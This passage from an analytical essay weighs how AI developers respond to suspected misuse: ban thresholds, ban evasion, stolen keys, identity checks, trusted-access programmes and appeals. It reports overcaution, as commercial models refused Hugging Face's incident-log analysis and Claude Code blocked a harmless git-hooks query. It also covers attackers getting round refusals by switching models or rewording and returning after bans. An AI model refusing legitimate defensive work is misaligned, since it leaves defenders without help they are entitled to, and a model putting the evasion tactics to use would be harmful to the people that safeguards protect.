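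With these figures, contradictory careers alone justify a review but no stronger response. When several responses pass their thresholds, the developer still has to compare them. At a probability of 5%, a ban is barely better than doing nothing and much worse than a review. A ban becomes better than a review at about 9%. Reviews also take investigators' time, which the table doesn't include. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10,090 flagged accounts would take one person about two and a half years.

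Developers don't publish probabilities like these. Anthropic has described a risk score that combines the threat a user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The threat part includes how clear the user's intent is and whether they try to evade detection. A combined score can help investigators decide whom to look at first. But someone who is certainly running a small fraud could get the same score as someone who might be designing a weapon, and the two cases call for different responses.

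When L is very large, the rule allows action on weak evidence. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether some of the research it had stopped was legitimate, and that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. If missing an offender does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A developer using the hypothetical detector above would then ban all 10,000 honest users it flagged, which is a good reason to look for a less harmful response.

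### What a ban prevents

Some bans come too late to prevent much. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped his design work, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models.

Banned users also come back. The operator who gave life scientists covert access to Claude was working again within weeks of his ban, using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban. Some users already have other accounts when one is banned. OpenAI linked one set of malware accounts to a single Russian-speaking operator who managed several at once.

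Others have another model ready. The returning influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. A Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic banned had also been running a downloaded model on his own network, and nobody can ban him from using that one.

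All this reduces L in the threshold rule. If a ban prevents only a tenth of the loss because the offender is soon working again elsewhere, L falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. The ease of returning is therefore a reason to want better evidence before a ban, though a developer may be tempted to ban more readily. A ban can still be worthwhile against an offender who will return, because he has to spend time and money on new accounts, and an investigator who knows his habits may recognise him sooner. Sharing the findings with other AI developers also makes it harder for him to switch to their services.

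When an offender uses a stolen API key, the activity appears to be the key owner's, so a ban can hit an innocent person. During the ShinyHunters intrusions, an attacker used one stolen key against other organisations for about three weeks. A developer might be 99% sure that someone was using that key for crime and still have no reason to suspect its owner.

The sensible response is to cancel the key and warn the owner. This stops the thief without closing the account, though the owner's software may stop working until he installs a new key. Keys that expire automatically also help. In Anthropic's programme for security professionals, keys in the basic tier now expire after seven days, and members must stop using them by 15 December 2026. Weekly expiry would have cut those three weeks to one at most, unless the thief could also steal the replacement.

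### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

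The refusals delayed honest people in an emergency, though Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. An attacker with similar hardware could have switched models just as Hugging Face did, but a small company without that hardware would have been worse off than either.

This fits what Campbell and colleagues found when they tested 2024 models on requests from student defenders. Models refused 28.7% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, and 50.0% when the student also said he was authorized to do the work. Overall refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5% across the three models, so these errors depend partly on developers' choices. The researchers also point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated defender may fail and leave the system exposed.

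Newer models refuse harmless security work too. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. The request was far from an attack on anyone, but Claude Code blocked it. One researcher's experience can't show how common such refusals are.

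A refusal also prevents less harm when other models will do the same task. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports on a letter from security leaders defending Anthropic's Fable 5. They wrote that its strict safeguards had become a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day, and that users could reproduce the disputed capability with models from OpenAI, other Claude models, or Chinese ones. Because they were defending Fable 5, the signatories had a reason to play down what was special about it. If they are right, a refusal by one model mainly delays an attacker for as long as it takes to open another.

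Users can work around a refusal they know about, but a defender who unknowingly receives a weaker answer may rely on it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would notify users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. These notices also show attackers which requests to reword, though an attacker who tests each answer would probably notice the difference anyway.

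### Asking for identity

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in certain situations, and sometimes for a live selfie. It doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. This should stop an operator who has only a picture of someone else's licence, but not one who pays an American to show their own licence and take the selfie, as facilitators already do when employers check identity.

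Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks all 10,090 flagged users for proof of identity. Using invented figures again, 70% of the operators fail, and so do 5% of the honest users, perhaps because a passport has expired or a phone has a bad camera. That means 63 operators and 500 honest users fail. About 11% of the users who failed are operators, which is well above the 4.8% threshold for a ban, even though most of the people banned would be honest. The other 27 operators pass and now look more trustworthy than before.

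Letting people try again would help many of the 500. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for contacting its staff. It is better to have a person review a failed check than to ban the user because of it.

Identity checks also collect the documents that operators want to steal. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users objected to the checks, which can record an ID number and date of birth as well as a picture of the document. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or train models on them. A thief could still try to take them from Persona.

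### Access for verified professionals

A developer can restrict its most sensitive capabilities to people who have shown who they are and why they need them, instead of checking everyone. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that its programme would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses security work less often. OpenAI says access should depend on verification and other evidence of trust, because it doesn't think it's appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

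Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and state that they meet security requirements. Users without approval can still look for flaws in their own code, but classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware.

GTG-2002, who posed as a security tester with support contracts, would have found it harder to get Anthropic's approval than to write a cover story in an instruction file. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. To work on customers' systems, an approved organisation has to apply again, describe the service and name a company officer who takes responsibility for it. A criminal could set up a company and lie on the form, but that would leave a record for investigators to check. Even an honest application wouldn't prove that a client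 had agreed to a particular test, because Anthropic approves the service, not each job.

Criminals also have reason to steal verified accounts, and Anthropic has seen them try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. A real professional may turn to crime too. The ShinyHunters attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties might have qualified as an independent researcher. For these reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep monitoring people after approving them. Anthropic generally requires members to allow data retention and human review of automated flags, and OpenAI may limit access for customers whose data it doesn't keep.

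### From virologists to website programmers

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that developers can't reliably judge a user's intent from content alone, and that they also need evidence about accounts and institutions, some retained data, and programmes for trusted users.

The first part of this argument applies even more strongly to programming jobs, because a request to repair a checkout page is ordinary, while a proposal to make a virus more transmissible is at least unusual.

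However, restricting programming help to trusted users would be a bad solution. In the invented example, asking all 10 million users for proof of identity would cause honest users about 1 million units of harm, at 0.1 each, and prevent at most 800 units of fraud. Restrictions make more sense in biology, where far fewer people need the most dangerous kinds of help and a single missed offender could do vastly more damage.

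Pushing offenders towards weaker models also works better in biology than in remote IT worker fraud. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a researcher planning bird flu experiments from getting help from its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged provided mainly clerical help. Having to use an older model would slow a North Korean worker down, but many older models can fix a website.

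An institutional affiliation is also weaker evidence of legitimacy here than in virology, where a researcher normally works for a laboratory that can explain what the research is for. Many honest freelancers have no institution to vouch for them, and a worker with a false identity may have a reputable employer who believes the identity is real. The television network that hired "Daniel B." would presumably have confirmed that he worked there.

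The part of Anthropic's conclusion that applies to programming is the need for account evidence, such as a login or email address that ties a user to a known persona. With that evidence, an AI developer can investigate a few programmers without demanding documents from the rest. Security testing is closer to biology, because fewer people need the sensitive capabilities and many of them have clients or employers who can confirm what they do.

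### Who gets flagged by mistake

A false positive rate of 0.1% can be an average of very different rates for different groups. Suppose, in the invented example, that 100,000 of the 10 million users are remote programmers with limited English, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but about half of the false flags fall on these programmers, who are 1% of the users.

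A detector could easily flag honest foreigners who work remotely, because they may also translate messages, ask about idioms and keep unusual hours. A Korean-speaking programmer in China, which has a large Korean minority, would also share the language and time zone of many North Korean scheme workers. An AI developer should therefore measure a detector's errors separately for groups like these before acting on its flags.

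An AI developer can ban people in countries it doesn't serve even if no one suspects them of a crime. Anthropic banned one researcher for evading its regional block. The researcher was cataloguing venom molecules with the stated aim of finding painkillers, though Anthropic also worried that some of the molecules could paralyse people. An honest student in the same country who uses a VPN breaks the same rule, and his connection looks like an offender's.

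Such users may turn to resellers, who can exploit them. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Someone else could then commit crimes from an honest buyer's account.

The verified programmes put independent security testers at a disadvantage. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, the lowest tier, and accepts applications to do customers' work only from approved organisations. That apparently excludes self-employed testers who work only on clients' systems, unless they can qualify as organisations. Waiting is also more of a problem for them than for a large firm, because they could finish a one-week job before hearing back. Anthropic now aims to answer applications within seven business days,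 up from two in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the page.

### Privacy and appeals

Human review is mild compared with a ban, but it means a stranger reads private conversations. Reviewing every flag in the invented example would expose about 10,000 honest people's conversations in order to examine 90 operators. An investigator could reduce this exposure by checking login records and summaries first, and opening the conversations only if those strengthened the suspicion.

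Security professionals have an additional worry, because their conversations may contain clients' passwords and details of unfixed flaws. When Hugging Face used its own machines, none of this material left them, which it saw as an advantage. But a developer can't investigate conversations it doesn't keep, and the covert platform for life scientists used a service that retained no data to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic plans a compromise in which eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, though individuals would still have to trust Anthropic with theirs.

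Appeals are meant to correct the mistakes that remain. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It had banned 690,000 accounts in the same months of 2025, less than a sixteenth as many, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The totals cover every kind of violation, and they don't show how many people Anthropic banned, because many of the accounts may be fakes that proxy services created by the thousand.

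These figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. The error rate could be far higher than 0.4%, since an honest user may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, or may not understand the form. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and won, about 420,000 bans, or 3.7%, would have been mistakes. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having investigators re-examine a random sample of all banned accounts, whether or not their owners appealed.

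An appeal works only if the user knows enough about the suspicion to answer it. A freelancer who knows that Anthropic doubts his identity can send a contract and a client's phone number, while one who receives only a general notice has to guess what to send. But a North Korean worker might send the same evidence, and his client might sincerely vouch for him. The reviewer would learn more by asking why the account contains three other people's work histories. A genuine careers adviser could explain that they belong to his clients and show their files as evidence.
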